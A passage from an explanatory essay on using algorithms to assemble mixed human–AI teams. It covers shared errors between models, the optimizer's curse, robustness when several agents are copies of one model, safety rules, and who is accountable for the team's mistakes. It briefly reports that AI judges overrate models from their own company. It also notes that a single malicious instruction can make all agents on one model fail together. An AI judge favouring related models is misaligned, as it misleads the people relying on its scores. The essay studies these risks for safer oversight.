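Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier test that requires no answer key. The manager asks both models whether each of two opposite statements is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this, they share an error.

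The test can prove that shared errors exist, but it can't show that they are absent. A model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so it passes. On three sets of statements, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11%. The manager could therefore use the test to reject a pair of agents, but would still need the audit to approve one.

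### Why an algorithm favours overrated teams

The algorithm compares estimates of each team's value. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their calculations for options that are all equally good. Each estimate is correct on average, but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Suppose ten teams would each produce 20 reports a week, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The estimate for the team the algorithm picks will be about 26 reports on average. With 105 teams, the average error is about 2.5 standard deviations, or ten reports.

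The error is smaller if one team really is better than the others, but the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the average error from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The error is also smaller if the estimates share the same mistakes. The manager's 105 teams overlap, so 2.5 probably overstates their error. But if the manager overrates M, the estimate for every team that includes M will be too high.

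#### Unfamiliar teams and rare errors

The algorithm tends to choose the teams whose failures the manager knows least about, because the least familiar teams have the most uncertain estimates. This makes overrating a team a safety problem, when otherwise choosing an overrated team from equally good ones would lead only to disappointment. Suppose ten teams are equally good. Five are familiar, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other five include a new agent, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. One of the new teams will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

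Serious errors are also rare, so a short trial may not reveal any. A team that lets a serious error through once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of finishing a 100-case trial without letting one through, and the algorithm would then rate that team as completely safe.

The manager might save time by having an AI model score the candidates. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. When the judge and the candidate make the same mistake, the judge marks it correct. An algorithm that uses these scores would favour the agents most likely to share the judge's errors.

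#### A 60% gain that wasn't there

Real studies of assignment algorithms often have this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. To test this practice, they simulated an algorithm that matches refugees with cities to increase employment, in a setting where no matching method could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed gains of about 60%.

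They also show that using separate data to choose and to evaluate the decisions doesn't always solve the problem, because the models built from each set of data can be wrong in the same direction. A safer method uses records of randomly made decisions and counts only the cases where the algorithm would have made the same choice. The developers of one refugee algorithm have since used this kind of method to show that their algorithm produces gains.

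If the manager chose at random among 105 teams, the choice would match the algorithm's in fewer than 1% of projects, so collecting enough matches would take far too long. More practically, the manager could toss a coin for each project to decide between the algorithm's team and the one the manager would have picked, and then compare the results.

Smith and Winkler suggest adjusting the estimates as well, by moving each one towards what the manager expected beforehand. Suppose similar teams produce 20 reports on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the error in an estimate of 28 also has a standard deviation of 4, the adjusted estimate is 24. If the team is unfamiliar and the error has a standard deviation of 8, the adjusted estimate is 21.6. This removes much of the advantage that unfamiliar teams get from uncertainty. But the manager needs a reasonable idea of how similar teams perform,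 and may not have one for a new kind of agent.

### Backup members that fail together

A k-robust team can lose any k members and still do the job. The test that Okimoto and colleagues use for this counts copies of one model as separate backups. Suppose M, N and Ben can all do statistics, and M and N run on the same model. The team can lose any two of the three, so its statistics work is 2-robust. But if the supplier withdraws the model, only Ben is left. If he then falls ill, nobody can do the statistics, even though the work was rated 2-robust and only two things went wrong.

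The difference can be very large for a team made up of copies. Suppose a team has three copies, each unavailable on 5% of days. The team is 2-robust whether or not the copies fail independently, but all three are unavailable on one day in 8,000 if their failures are independent, and on one day in 20 if every failure comes from the model they share.

Wrong answers are harder to deal with than missing members, because everyone seems to be working normally. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture collapse. One unusual case or malicious instruction can make every agent on the same model fail at once, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. Kohli uses a formula that puts a number on the lost independence. If k members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

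k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.8, three copies are worth 1.15 votes, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.25.

The manager can improve the robustness test by counting separate models and people instead of members. M and N then count as one and Ben as another, so the team's statistics work is only 1-robust. This version handles outages and withdrawn models well, but it still overstates protection against wrong answers, because models from different companies share many errors.

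Full robustness may cost too much. *Robust Multiagent Collaboration Through Weighted Max-Min T-Joins* (2026) describes two weaker standards that other researchers have proposed. A partially robust team keeps some of its abilities after a loss, and a recoverable team is one the manager can repair cheaply. For example, Cai could work elsewhere and step in if M becomes unavailable. This is a sensible plan for an outage, but it doesn't help with undetected errors, because nobody knows the team needs repair.

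### Safety rules and what they cost

A manager can give the algorithm rules that every team must satisfy, and see how much each rule reduces the expected output. In the earlier example with people A and B and agents M and N, which run on the same model, the best division was worth 19.

| Rule | Best division allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | A with M, B with N | 19 |
| Every agent works with at least one person | A with M, B with N | 19 |
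| No team has two agents on the same model | A with M, B with N | 19 |
| Every agent works with at least two people | All four together | 17 |
| Both of the last two rules | A, B and M together, N idle | 12 |

Two of the rules leave the total unchanged, because the best division already satisfies them. Requiring two people worsens the total by 2. Combining that rule with the limit on shared models worsens it by 7, because there are too few people to supervise both agents separately. The totals leave out the benefit of catching more errors, so they are not enough to judge whether a rule is worth adopting.

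#### People who can judge the work

A rule that requires two people on a team is useful only if they can judge the work. If the rule sets only the number, an algorithm that maximises output will assign the two people the other teams can most easily spare, and they may know nothing about contracts. The rule should therefore require people who have shown they can find planted errors in this kind of work without the agent's help. It should also account for how many answers they have time to check.

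#### Planning for the worst case

The algorithm could also choose the team with the best result in the worst situation the manager can foresee. Suppose one team produces 20 reports a week if M works normally and 6 if an update makes M worse. Another team relies less on M and produces 17 if M works normally and 13 after a bad update. If there is a 10% chance of a bad update, the first team averages 18.6 reports a week and the second 16.6. The algorithm would choose the second team because it produces more after a bad update, even though it averages 2 fewer reports a week.

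This is reasonable if the missing reports would do serious harm, but the choice depends heavily on which situations the manager includes. The algorithm won't protect against confident wrong answers from M if the manager leaves them off the list. And if the list includes a disaster that would stop every team, all the teams have the same worst case, so the objective scores them equally.

#### Re-forming teams after an update

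A model update can change M's skills and which errors it shares with others, so the manager should repeat the tests and run the algorithm again. Changing the team every time is also risky, because people who have just started working together don't know each other's strengths. It makes more sense to keep the current team unless it breaks a safety rule or the expected gain from changing it is larger than what the team would lose by starting again. If the tests take a week and the supplier updates M every month, the manager must either keep using the old version during the tests or accept that the team is unchecked for about a quarter of the time.

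### Who is answerable for a mixed team's mistakes?

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that an AI member can't take full responsibility for a decision. It may therefore be unclear who in the team is responsible. The manager can formally make Ben responsible by having him approve everything M does. But Ben can fairly be held responsible for an action only if he knew about it, could judge it, and had the time and authority to stop it. If he has time to check only a quarter of M's answers, his approval of the rest mainly gives the company someone to blame.

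One solution is to slow M down until Ben can keep up. Another is to require his approval only for actions that would be hard to undo. Experts at a workshop described in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggested that agents should ask for consent and should not be able to make payments or modify files on their own.

Yurrita and colleagues used the workshop and a review of 93 papers to write 24 guidelines, which they presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. Several concern safety:

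- Organisations should audit their mixed teams periodically.
- Teams should correct agents that stray from the team's goals.
- Agents' actions should be visible to the people they work with.
- Teams should adapt when people's knowledge or the AI system changes.

The guidelines assign separate duties to the agent, the people working with it, the team's designer and the organisation. This is more useful than making "the team" responsible, because only some of its members can be held accountable. It also makes clear that people other than Ben may be at fault. If the algorithm assigns him to review work he can't judge, whoever approved the algorithm's objective should be held accountable for that.

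Nobody has shown that the guidelines reduce harm. Ten further experts considered how the guidelines might prevent problems in imagined situations, and generally found them clear and relevant to workplaces. One expert liked the idea of recording failures but warned that "people tend to write really bad documentation". Yurrita and colleagues say that errors passing between agents remain hard to control with current systems.

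### The case for and against optimisation

The best argument for optimisation is that someone has to write the criteria down. An auditor can then read the objective, change one of the inputs and see whether the team changes. If a manager had chosen the team by intuition, the auditor could only ask for the reasons afterwards. An algorithm can also apply a rule to every possible team without making exceptions for a favourite colleague or a deadline. As the table of rules shows, the manager can also use it to see how much a safety rule would reduce output before anyone decides to drop the rule.

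The main argument against choosing teams by optimisation is that an algorithm pursues the wrong objective as effectively as the right one. If v(S) counts only finished work, a careful reviewer who slows the team down lowers it, and the algorithm will leave that person out wherever the rules allow. A manager choosing by hand might make this mistake once, but an algorithm will repeat it in every team it forms. An algorithm also compares many more teams than a person could, so it is more likely to find one that looks excellent because of an error in the estimates. The manager may then be less willing to question the choice because the numbers are precise.

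These arguments support using the algorithm to enforce safety rules and propose several good teams, with a manager making the final choice. The manager can consider things the value function leaves out, but may also bring back the favouritism the rules were meant to prevent. Asking the manager for a written reason whenever they reject the top-ranked team would at least give the auditor something to check.

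A direct test would compare mixed teams chosen by an algorithm with those chosen in the ordinary way, and count the serious errors the teams fail to catch. None of the experiments described so far does this. Andrejczuk's classroom experiments compared an algorithm's teams with teachers' teams, but all the members were human and the results concerned performance. The National Academies committee wrote in 2022 that very little was known about how to assemble long-lasting, flexible teams with enough backup.

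Such a trial would be feasible if the researchers planted the errors. To reliably distinguish a miss rate of 8.2% of cases from one of 3.2%, they would need roughly 330 cases for each kind of team, and more if misses cluster within teams. If they waited for natural errors that occur once in 200 cases in one group and once in 400 in the other, they would need more than 9,000 cases for each. The trial should also include a third group of teams, chosen by an algorithm with safety rules, because optimising within those rules could have the opposite effect to optimising for output alone.
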